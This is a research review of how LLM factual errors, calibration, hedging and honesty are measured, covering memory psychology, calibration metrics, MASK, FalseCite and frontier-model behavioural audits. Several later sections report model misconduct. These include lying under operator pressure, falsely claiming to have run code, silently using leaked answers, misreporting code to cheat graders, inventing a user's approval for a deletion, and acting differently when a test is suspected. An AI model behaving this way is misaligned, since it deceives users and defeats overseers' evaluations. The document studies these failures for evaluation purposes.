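The model's error rate would be 10% when it volunteered the facts and 7% when asked for them. The whole difference comes from the 70 facts it got wrong in only one of the two conditions, 50 when volunteering them and 20 when asked. If volunteering had no effect, these 70 would split about evenly, and a split of 50 to 20 would be very unlikely by chance. The calculation would need some adjustment because claims from the same reply are related. Someone who re-asked only the 100 false claims would see the model correct half of them but would miss the 20 facts it got wrong only when asked.

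A test of this size is practical. The models that Tu and colleagues studied made between 41 and 68 claims per biography, so about 25 biographies would supply 1,000 claims. Asking five questions about each claim and collecting two answers to each question would produce 10,000 short replies. HalluHard's annotators needed five minutes per claim, and at that rate checking the facts by hand would take about 83 hours. The same evidence could be used to grade both the volunteered claims and the separate answers.

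## What does each kind of error reveal about calibration?

A model that volunteers a false claim may have misjudged how likely the claim was to be true, which is a calibration error. Or it may have correctly judged the claim doubtful and stated it anyway, in which case the problem is how sure the model has to be before it speaks. We can't detect this second problem from a wrong answer to a question the model had to answer, because the model didn't have the option of staying silent.

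### Monitoring and control in human memory

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, separated these two abilities in people. They distinguished between the *quantity* and *accuracy* of what someone remembers. Quantity is the share of all the facts in question that the person gets right, and accuracy is the share of the person's statements that are right. A witness who names three of the five people present at an event has a quantity of 60% and an accuracy of 100%. If the witness also names someone who wasn't there, accuracy drops to 75% and quantity stays the same. The two measures are always equal when people have to answer every question, so only a test that lets them skip questions can show how they decide what to report.

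In their model, a person first retrieves a best candidate answer from memory, then estimates the probability that it is right (*monitoring*). The person volunteers the answer only if that probability reaches a threshold (*control*). People set the threshold according to what they stand to gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one.

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer everything and rate their confidence in each answer. The second time, they could skip questions, and they earned money for right answers. One group lost as much for an error as it gained for a right answer, and the other lost ten times as much.

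When students who wrote their own answers had to answer every question, they got 47% right. When those with the smaller penalty could skip questions, 76% of the answers they gave were right, but they answered only 38% of all the questions correctly. Barely 1% of answers changed between the two rounds, so the students became more accurate by leaving out wrong answers rather than by remembering better, though they also left out some right ones. Students with the larger penalty were even more accurate but withheld more right answers.

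The students set a higher confidence threshold for volunteering an answer when the penalty was larger. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold as the confidence level that best separated volunteered answers from withheld ones. It averaged 61% with the smaller penalty and 84% with the larger. The thresholds that would have maximised expected winnings were 50% and 91%.

A high threshold is only useful if monitoring works. In a second experiment, 30 students answered both ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as one about the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The students used similar thresholds for both. Being allowed to skip questions raised their accuracy from 28% to 75% on the ordinary ones but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy rose from 11% to 63% on a set of non-deceptive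 questions that were just as hard.

Psychologists disagree about how best to measure the two abilities. Koriat and Goldsmith argued that signal detection theory, a standard method for separating sensitivity from bias, cannot properly handle tests that let people withhold answers. *No Special K!* (2007) proposes a version of the theory that can, and tests it on people who answered college entrance exam questions under different penalties for errors. Both approaches still treat the threshold for answering as separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

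People can also give a less precise answer instead of staying silent. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to include this choice of "grain size", meaning how general or precise an answer is. Someone unsure how long the Eiffel Tower held its height record could correctly say "for decades" instead of "until 1950". A language model could avoid many volunteered errors in the same way, without leaving anything out.

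### Three models with perfect calibration

Suppose models A and B both have 90% confidence in the same 60 claims and 40% confidence in the same 40 others. Both are perfectly calibrated, so 54 of the first group and 16 of the second are right. If someone asks for all 100 claims and forbids abstention, each model makes 30 errors. The models differ only when they can choose what to say, because A states claims only above 80% confidence and B states them above 30%. Model C has 70% confidence in each of the 100 claims and is right about 70, so it is perfectly calibrated too.

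Two measures are in common use for scoring confidence. For *calibration error*, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each. If bin b contains n_b of the N answers, then

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|.

A score of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The *Brier score* skips the bins and compares each answer's confidence with its outcome:

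Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (s − z)²,

where s is the confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% in 60 facts, 40% in 40 | 90% in 60 facts, 40% in 40 | 70% in all 100 |
| States a fact if confidence is above | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors when forced to answer | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
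| Errors when free to choose | 6 of 60 | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Models A, B and C have the same calibration error on a forced test, even when their confidence is recorded perfectly. The Brier score separates C from A and B because it also rewards a model for giving right and wrong answers different levels of confidence. Only the models' free replies separate A from B, but they don't separate B from C.

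B and C make the same volunteered errors but need different remedies. Raising B's threshold to 80% would remove 24 false claims and 16 true ones, making B behave exactly like A. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is, which determines the best threshold. With any threshold above 70%, C would volunteer no claims at all, so it would first have to learn which of its facts are less reliable.

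Someone can also be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Koriat and Goldsmith describe a person who gives every right answer 41% confidence and every wrong one 40%. A confidence threshold between the two figures would remove every error and keep every right answer.

A real model's threshold is harder to infer than a student's. The students earned money for each right answer, so they probably skipped questions because they were unsure. A model may leave the height record out of a reply about the Eiffel Tower because it has low confidence in the date or because it treated the record as irrelevant. To estimate the threshold, an evaluator would need requests for which all the facts in question are equally relevant, and the model's confidence in each fact, whether stated or omitted.

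### What models report when asked

*Elicited confidence* is the confidence a model states when asked for it. On short factual questions, models have stated far too much confidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on SimpleQA's questions, first without answer options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. Adding the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73% and lowered its calibration error from 0.45 to 0.04.

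GPT-4o's self-assessment had hardly changed, though. If a model is overconfident at almost every confidence level, its calibration error is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. By this estimate, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 80% without options and between 70% and 77% with them, so most of the improvement in calibration came from easier questions. The same calculation for the other five models gives average confidence of 82% to 86% without options, although their accuracies ranged from 5% to 20%. The models seem to have reported similar confidence regardless of how much they knew.

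The choice of questions also exaggerates overconfidence. SimpleQA is biased towards questions that GPT-4 got wrong, which makes it a little like the deceptive questions in the memory experiment. A model can look severely overconfident on such a set and well calibrated elsewhere. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had a calibration error of 70.5% on SimpleQA but only 3.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Its average confidence was around 90% on both, but its accuracy was 21% on SimpleQA and 91% on MedQA.

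Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, had models debate identical copies of themselves and privately report their chances of winning. The two chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%, but it was 64% after the opening speeches and 75% by the end. Unusually hard questions can't explain this overconfidence, though it is about winning an argument rather than about a fact.

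### Rare errors and flat confidence

Calibration error can also hide the most harmful mistakes. Wu and colleagues propose a score based on a hypothetical user who acts on an answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. The higher the threshold, the more the user loses from an error. They average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so a right answer with confidence s scores s points and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer loses 1.4 points at 90% confidence and 3.6 points at 99%, while its Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98.

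Of the 12 models tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error on SimpleQA, at 68.1% and 68.8%, but their scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave many more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

Wu and colleagues then corrected the stated confidence, using a separate set of questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level were right. Llama's calibration error fell to 1.5%, and its score rose to 0.02. A model that always reports zero confidence scores 0, and one with Llama's 19% accuracy that reported 19% confidence in every answer would also score 0.02. The corrected model was therefore close to Model C, because its confidence was well calibrated but of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

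When Wu and colleagues asked Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each, its score improved from −2.97 to −0.25 with little change in accuracy. Elicited confidence therefore depends partly on how the request is worded, so a score from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model is overconfident.

Asking for confidence before the model answers can also improve calibration. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, which asks a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly. The model answers the questions separately. Across nine sets of science questions, GPT-4o's average calibration error was 23% when it gave an answer and a confidence level together, and 13% with the new method.

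Part of that gain came from asking for one estimate across ten questions. When GPT-4o answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, its average error was 18%, so separating the estimate from the answers accounts for only about half of the improvement. The method also made Llama-3-70B underconfident on easy material, raising its calibration error on college biology from 1% to 17%.

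More importantly, a count can't show whether the model can identify its wrong answers. Model C could correctly predict that it would get seven out of ten questions right and still be unable to identify the three it would get wrong. To decide whether to include a particular fact in a reply, a model needs to estimate how likely that fact is to be correct.

None of these methods measures the model's own threshold. In Wu and colleagues' score, the imaginary user decides which answers to act on, so models A and B would both get 0.44, and C would get 0.34. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the threshold more directly by varying the penalty for errors. Several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so extreme that the best strategy was to abstain often, whereas the students in the memory experiment responded to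 penalties by raising their thresholds. The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is appropriate because a penalty makes an answer riskier to give but no less likely to be true.

Most of the models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the penalty, but too weakly. In both studies, better confidence estimates would not have been enough unless the models also acted on them.

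### Do hedges track accuracy?

Users rarely ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. They are more likely to see a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". A *volunteered hedge* is one the model adds without being asked. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) cites Yona and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models' reports of their own certainty are often unreliable.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, tested hedges in short and long answers. Like SLAQ, their benchmark pairs separate short questions with a long request for the same facts. For example, a request about *The Godfather* lists the director, the running time and several other details to include. The facts come from Wikidata and cover people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. Yang and colleagues asked a model each short question five times and classed the fact as unknown to the model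 if all five answers were wrong.

The prompts instructed the models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, so these hedges were requested. Even so, all ten models hedged on fewer than 10% of the facts they didn't know, in both short and long replies. For eight of the ten, the share was smaller in long replies.

Random hedging gives a baseline for judging whether the hedges fell in the right places. If a model hedged at random, the share of its hedges that fell on unknown facts would equal the share of all facts that were unknown. The first column below gives the share of all facts that were unknown, calculated from the published rates for long replies.

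| Model | Facts that were unknown | Hedges that fell on unknown facts | Unknown facts that got a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15% | 14% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 32% | 44% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 23% | 40% | 0.8% |

GPT-4's hedges were no better placed than random ones. The other two models' hedges tracked their knowledge to some extent, but they were so rare that a reader who ignored every hedged fact would have avoided almost none of the errors.

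These figures make the models' hedging look slightly worse than it was, because a fact counted as known if the model got it right at least once in five tries. A model that gets a fact right only 20% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of passing that test, and a sensible hedge on that fact would then count as misplaced. The models are also old, and current ones may hedge more often or more accurately.

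Yang and colleagues also trained models to hedge. Training on long replies improved short answers too, but training on short answers did not improve long replies. A developer who trains a model to express doubt when answering direct questions therefore can't assume that it will also express doubt about facts inside a paragraph.

To test whether models volunteer hedges, an evaluation would use the same requests without the instruction about uncertainty. Models that hedge so seldom when told to are unlikely to hedge more often unprompted, but that is a guess. The comparison would be worth making because a difference between the two conditions would show how much of a model's failure to express uncertainty comes from its default threshold for expressing it.

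### Certain errors about known facts

Models make some errors even though they have the right information. Simhi and colleagues looked for these errors in small open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model got right every time. Then they asked those questions again with different text around them, such as an instruction to be accurate or an ordinary request for help. Between 3% and 14% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

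To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with true answers. This corrected 13–21% of errors on questions the models had previously got right, compared with 5–7% on questions they had always got wrong. Most errors of both kinds remained, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't prove it in each case.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty from the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word), from the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and from how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. By these measures, the models were highly certain of 9–43% of their errors about known facts. Such errors were uncommon, and multiplying these percentages by the error rates for the ordinary wordings gives highly certain errors on at most about 5% of the questions that a model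 had answered correctly six times.

The same high-certainty errors recurred across different wordings more often than randomly chosen errors did, so they aren't just noise. In one test of Mistral, the overlap was 41% for high-certainty errors and 14% for random ones.

These mistakes may not show overconfidence. Model A makes six errors with 90% confidence, exactly as many as a calibrated model should make. To establish overconfidence, an evaluator also has to count the right answers given with the same confidence. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence and 30 are wrong, it is slightly underconfident, because a calibrated model would get about 50 wrong.

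It is also difficult to treat a token probability as a belief. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to an answer, and explicitly does not assume that a real model has a consistent set of such probabilities. The Greenland example shows why this caution is needed, because if a model strongly favours "polar bear" after one prompt and "Arctic fox" after another, it has no single level of confidence that could be too high. Simhi and colleagues' term, "certainty misalignment", is better than "overconfidence", and "inconsistency" would do for most purposes.

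The name given to these errors affects the choice of remedy. A higher threshold would let them through, just as it let "Sydney" through for the students, but someone who saw them as a sign of a low threshold might still train the model to speak only when it is more certain. Simhi and colleagues found that methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on this group. Asking for the same fact in several wordings would be a better check, since a change of wording exposed the errors.

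## How do red teams separate a model's own errors from errors they induce?

Changing a prompt's wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the Arctic fox instead of the polar bear after an instruction to be truthful. The model and the prompt both contribute to such an error. Red teams have to separate the two in nearly every test, because their job is to write prompts that bring out bad behaviour. In a behavioural audit, a judge model reads each conversation and decides whether the model's falsehoods were unprompted. In a pressure test, the tester deliberately pressures the model and measures how much its answers change.

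### How a behavioural audit works

Anthropic's September 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 used one model to investigate another:

1. The investigator model receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of which people wrote by hand.
2. It sets up the scenario. It can write the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model), play the user and invent the results of tools. It can also give the model under test real tools on an isolated computer.
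3. It probes the model. It can rewind or restart, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen traits, with a maximum of 10.
5. Anthropic averages the scores for each trait over about 4,100 sessions per model.

Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards were the investigators, and Mythos 5 was also the judge.

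Several traits concern honesty, and small changes to a scenario decide which of them applies. Suppose a company that sells tickets to the Eiffel Tower uses the model to answer visitors' questions. By Anthropic's definitions, the false height record could count in any of these ways:

| What happens | Trait it counts under |
|---|---|
| The system prompt tells the model to give visitors the false record, and it does | Compliance with deception toward user |
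| The system prompt only tells the model to sell tickets, and it knowingly invents the record | User deception |
| A visitor mentions the false record, and the model agrees in order to please | Sycophancy |
| The model wrongly tells a visitor that the company's brochure contains the record | Input hallucination |
| The model believes the record and states it | None of these |

Anthropic defines sycophancy, like user deception, as unprompted, but here that means only that nobody asked the model to agree. The visitor still supplied the false claim, so this report counts the error in the third row as induced.

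None of the eight traits that Anthropic groups under misleading users covers sincere factual mistakes, so a model could score very well on honesty and still repeatedly get facts such as height records wrong.

The scores also combine how often a behaviour occurs with how bad it is, so they are not error rates. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every trait, including traits the scenario gave the model no occasion to show. Suppose scores run from 1 to 10 and only 100 of 4,100 sessions give the model a reason to lie. A model that lies in half of those, scoring 9 each time and 1 everywhere else, averages 1.10, compared with 1.00 for a model that never lies. A gap that looks negligible on a chart can therefore reflect a large difference in the few sessions that give the model a reason to lie. For this reason, Anthropic advises readers to use the scores mainly to compare models.

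The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 still has a behavioural audit and a separate section on honesty, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review that follows the card's order.

### Tests that apply pressure

An audit judge has to guess whether the model believed what it said. In the MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), the tester instead asks neutrally for the model's belief, asks again with pressure from the user or the system prompt, and compares the two answers. Anthropic defines the honesty rate as the share of prompts on which the model did not contradict its own belief under pressure.

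Suppose a model tested on MASK says, when asked neutrally, that the Eiffel Tower lost its height record in 1930. If it then says 1950 because a system prompt tells it to promote the tower, it has contradicted itself and fails. A model that says 1950 both times passes, because its answers are wrong but consistent. By Anthropic's definition, a model that dodges the question under pressure also passes. MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure, and neither ignorance nor bad calibration lowers the score directly.

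The comparison depends on the model having a stable belief. If a model sometimes answers "1930" and sometimes "1950" without any pressure, some of its contradictions will be due to chance. A tester can check for this by asking the neutral question several times and excluding the facts on which the answers vary.

A false-premise question can induce an error by assuming something untrue, as when it asks in which round Djokovic lost at a tournament he never played in. Pass rates on the false-premise questions in MISHAP-Bench varied widely between models, but a failure has two possible causes. The model may have known that the premise was false and gone along with it, or it may already have held the same false belief. Only the first is an error that the question induced. Asking for the fact neutrally, as in MASK, would tell the two apart. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview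 treats false premises, MASK and hallucinated inputs as three separate tests, which makes sense because a model could easily do well on one and badly on another.

Ordinary users also pressure models, usually without meaning to. The Decoder's *Confident user prompts make LLMs more likely to hallucinate* reports 2025 results from Phare, a multilingual benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard. Phrases such as "I am 100% sure that..." or "My teacher told me that..." made some models up to 15% worse at correcting false claims. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma 3 27B were especially vulnerable, while Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick were much less so.

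Requests for short answers had a larger effect, lowering some models' resistance to hallucination by as much as 20%. Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini got significantly worse, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro barely changed. The Phare study's explanation is that refuting a false claim takes more words than accepting it.

Telling a model to "answer briefly" can pressure it into error without suggesting any particular falsehood. The instruction can stop a model from making extra claims, but it can also stop it from correcting a false premise, which complicates the advice evaluators might draw from short-form tests. The ban on explanation in AA-Omniscience does little harm when the questions are sound, but the same ban on a false-premise test would probably make models look more likely to accept false premises than they are.

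Another kind of push is a citation. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, built a dataset called FalseCite from 82,000 false claims. About 47,000 came from FEVER, a fact-checking collection, and the rest combined exam questions from SciQ, a science dataset, with their wrong answers. The researchers gave each claim to a model in three forms. One was the bare claim, such as "The Backstreet Boys formed in 1998." The second attributed the claim to a source chosen at random, and the third to a source that suited the topic, such as experts at PopCulture.com. The judge, GPT-4.1, labelled these shares of the replies as hallucinated:

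| Model | Claim alone | Random citation | Matching citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |

GPT-4o-mini was the most reliable of the three models without a citation, but citations raised its error rate the most, by about 40 points. A test without citations would have missed this weakness. Even the bare prompt asserts something false, so the first column measures how often a model goes along with a plain assertion, not how often it makes unprompted errors. The other two columns show how much a fake source adds to that rate.

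Random citations worked better than matching ones on all three models, which is surprising because a suitable source should be more convincing. The judge, GPT-4.1, may be part of the reason. It had no internet access, so the researchers told it to assess the claim and disregard the citation if it couldn't confirm the source. In one of their examples, it still marked a reply as hallucinated because the citation was implausible. Random pairing produces more implausible citations, so it could raise the measured hallucination rate even if the models were no more likely to accept the claim.

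Mao and colleagues also found that the judge was right only 75.2% of the time on another hallucination benchmark, but random mistakes can't easily explain the main result. If the judge were wrong equally often in both directions, a measured rate of 24% would correspond to a true rate of about zero, and a measured rate of 64% to about 77%, so the effect of citations would look smaller than it was. Mistakes caused by the citations themselves are more worrying, and ruling them out would require a sample of replies labelled by people.

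### When the two kinds of test disagree

Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on one kind of test but got worse on the other. In the audit, Anthropic found it somewhat more honest than the company's earlier models. It misrepresented files, tool results and users' messages significantly less often, falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often, and was less sycophantic. On the other traits related to misleading users, its scores were broadly similar to those of recent models.

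On MASK, by contrast, its honesty rate was lower than those of the Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 904 prompts, so the sampling error on a single model's rate is at most about three percentage points in either direction.

The fall came from system prompts that steered the model towards claims it had rejected when asked neutrally. It wrote that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids, and it endorsed claims about the Denver airport. In its reasoning before the reply, it noted that the claim was false but went along with the request, partly because it judged the result "low-harm".

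These findings suggest that Mythos 5.1 is less inclined than its predecessors to mislead users on its own initiative, but more inclined to do so when an operator asks. The audit also found that the model cooperated slightly more with human misuse than Claude Opus 5 did, which is consistent with the second change. A single honesty score would have averaged the two changes and might have shown no difference.

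The seriousness of the MASK result depends on what the user knows. An operator might run a game with a character who believes the moon landing was faked, and a player who understands this is not harmed. Someone who asks the same model about the moon landing in an ordinary chat window can't see the system prompt and may believe the answer. If the model guesses wrong about who is reading, it may therefore misjudge whether a lie is harmless.

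Neither result provides much evidence about calibration, because a model that recognises a claim as false and makes it anyway isn't overconfident about it. The closed-book results are more relevant to calibration, and in those Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5.

### What agents report about their own work

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps and then usually reports what it did. A checker can compare the report with the log of the agent's actions instead of searching the web, so the report is much easier to check than a volunteered claim about a height record.

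It is harder to decide whether such a report is unprompted. A user who asks for a bug fix hasn't asked whether the agent finished, but would expect to be told. "I fixed the bug" answers that implied question, so a false claim to have fixed it is closer to a prompted misstatement. If the agent also describes tests the user never mentioned, that description is unprompted. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It wrote in its notes that the second "wins decisively" in its runs, but it had run nothing because it couldn't execute code in that session.

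Anthropic measured false reports during training with a classifier that flags an episode if the model's final account contradicts what it did. In environments shared with older models, it flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes. The figures were 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent ones. The classifier is designed to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher, and the trend across models is more informative than the rates themselves.

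Models stay silent about a fault far more often than they give a false account of it. In another test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, for example in a newer release of the same software package. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This rate was lower than Opus 5's and higher than Mythos 5's, though the samples were too small for the difference from Mythos 5 to be significant. The 70.1% can't be compared directly with the 0.18%, because Anthropic selected these tasks for their leaks, while the 0.18% comes from a wide range of training episodes. But the two figures suggest that a test that checks only for false statements will miss most of what a user would want to know.

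OpenAI's models have a similar weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of its November tests, in which both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

An omission is not a misstatement, since it contains no false claim. Suppose an agent writes a function and two of its 40 tests fail. It could end in any of these ways:

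- It reports that the function is ready and doesn't mention the tests. This is an omission.
- It adds that all 40 tests passed, though nobody asked. This is an unprompted misstatement.
- The user asks whether any tests failed, and it says no. This is a prompted misstatement, and also a denial.

Anthropic's audit scores omissions and false completion claims as separate traits. To measure denial, an evaluator also has to save the agent's original report and then ask the agent directly about any failures. If the agent admits them, it had the information and either left it out or didn't think it important, and users can protect themselves by asking. If it denies them, users have to read the log to find out.

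Some denials are hard to spot even for someone looking for them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher posting as peralice (2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a way to cheat. Automatic graders flagged some of its solutions, but the model explained them so convincingly that the flags at first looked like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code, and that the real numbers materially changed what the solution did. The researcher describes the findings, which came from only a couple of days of work, as tentative.

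In work published in December 2025, OpenAI tried training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit when it had broken its instructions. After giving its answer, the model wrote a second output, called a confession, which listed the instructions it was supposed to follow and stated whether it had followed them. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admissions could not lower the reward for the original answer. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

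What that figure means depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke its instructions in 22% of cases, it hid one violation in five, but if it did so in only 8.8%, it hid half of them. Because the model writes confessions on request, a good record of confessing doesn't show that it would mention the same fault in an ordinary report. A confession also can't reveal an error the model hasn't detected, such as a sincere belief in the 1950 height record.

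### How far to trust the labels

Even an "unprompted" lie may be partly caused by the scenario, as in Luikham's tests of spontaneous deception. The investigator in Anthropic's audit can even write some of the model's earlier turns for it. If one of those turns contains a falsehood, the model may repeat it to stay consistent, much as GPT-4 invented factors to support a wrong answer about a prime number.

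Running the same scenario without the temptation to mislead would show how much the temptation contributed. Suppose a model misleads customers in 12 of 100 conversations when the system prompt sets a sales target, and in 2 of 100 when it doesn't. The model is responsible for all 12 in the sense that nobody told it to lie. But a company that sets no targets should expect a rate closer to 2%, so reporting only the 12% figure would mislead that company.

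Judges also have to infer intent, and similar evidence can support different conclusions. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, Anthropic found two cases in which the model invented a statement by a user. In one, the model needed explicit approval for a deletion and made up a quotation from the user. The deletion would have freed computing power for the user's experiment, so the invention had an obvious purpose. In the other, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had also made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. This invention was just as complete, but it looks more like confusion than deceit.

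Tools that read a model's internal states may eventually help. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal activity at a given word into a written description. When applied to the browser game, it described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which is better evidence of deliberate fabrication than the reply alone. However, Anthropic used the method mainly on transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so the results can't show how often models knowingly fabricate. The descriptions also come from another model and may be wrong.

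A judge from the same family as the model under test could be too lenient. Anthropic checked for this by telling a model that a transcript came either from Claude or from another company's model. Mythos 5.1 scored the same bad behaviour 0.1 points more leniently on a 10-point scale when told the author was Claude. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, so Mythos 5, the judge in the September audit, was probably not affected much. If Mythos 5 was biased, it would have favoured all the Claude models in the comparison.

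The most serious problem is that models often suspect a test. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating an audit scenario as a test and letting that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found a clear connection in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because the same 43% could come from a model that behaves almost identically whether or not it suspects a test, or from one that behaves well only when it does.

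The limited evidence suggests that the effect varies by model and behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour in the audit rose modestly, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Those are responses to instructions, so the model's scores for induced behaviour may have understated its misbehaviour more than its other scores did.

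The newest models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. peralice added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single environment and measured cheating rather than false statements. It also told the models about the test, which is different from the models suspecting one. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough that any low deception score for that model needs a similar check before anyone relies on it.

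Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 appeared to regard a scenario as fake and took a forbidden action anyway. Something similar could lower a MASK score, because a model that takes a strange system prompt about the moon landing for a game or a test may see no harm in playing along, though it might be more careful with a real reader. In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the model, and "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's intended meaning.

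Realistic material should give models fewer clues that they are being tested. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. The model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Those flags cover much more than false statements, but the same transcripts could be searched for false reports. Anthropic also starts a few of its audit sessions from real internal work. But a transcript that one model produced can seem unnatural to another, and results from a test built around a few real incidents may not generalise to others.

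## Do these scores show whether a model stays within its competence?

A model can pass every test for lying and still make claims it has no basis for. It stays within its competence if it makes claims only where it has the knowledge to support them, and otherwise says so. There are three limits it can overstep, and an assistant that sells tickets for the Eiffel Tower could overstep any of them:

- It could exceed what it knows, for example by giving a date for the height record that it never properly learned, though any encyclopaedia has it.
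- It could exceed what anyone can know, for example by describing an engineer who never existed.
- It could exceed what its role or the request covers, for example by recommending a dose of a sedative to a visitor who mentions a fear of heights. The dose might be correct, so checking facts would not reveal the problem.

Short-form benchmarks such as SimpleQA test the first limit, because their questions have known answers that a particular model may not have learned. Benchmarks with questions that a model should decline mostly test the second limit.

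### Questions a model should decline

*PHANTOMBENCH* tests 23 models on concepts that don't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026) made these concepts by recombining pieces of real terms and names, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They kept only results that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411 concepts from fields such as medicine, law and public events. There is nothing to know about these concepts, so any reply that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination.

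Six small open models hallucinated 16% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant. The second question implies that the concept is real, so a model that invents a meaning has partly been led into the misstatement. On a smaller set of invented terms, the corresponding rates were 6% and 42% for the newest model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 7% and 37% for its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the newer model was no better overall. These models answered from memory, and Jung and Gonen note that web search often helps because it finds nothing for an invented term.

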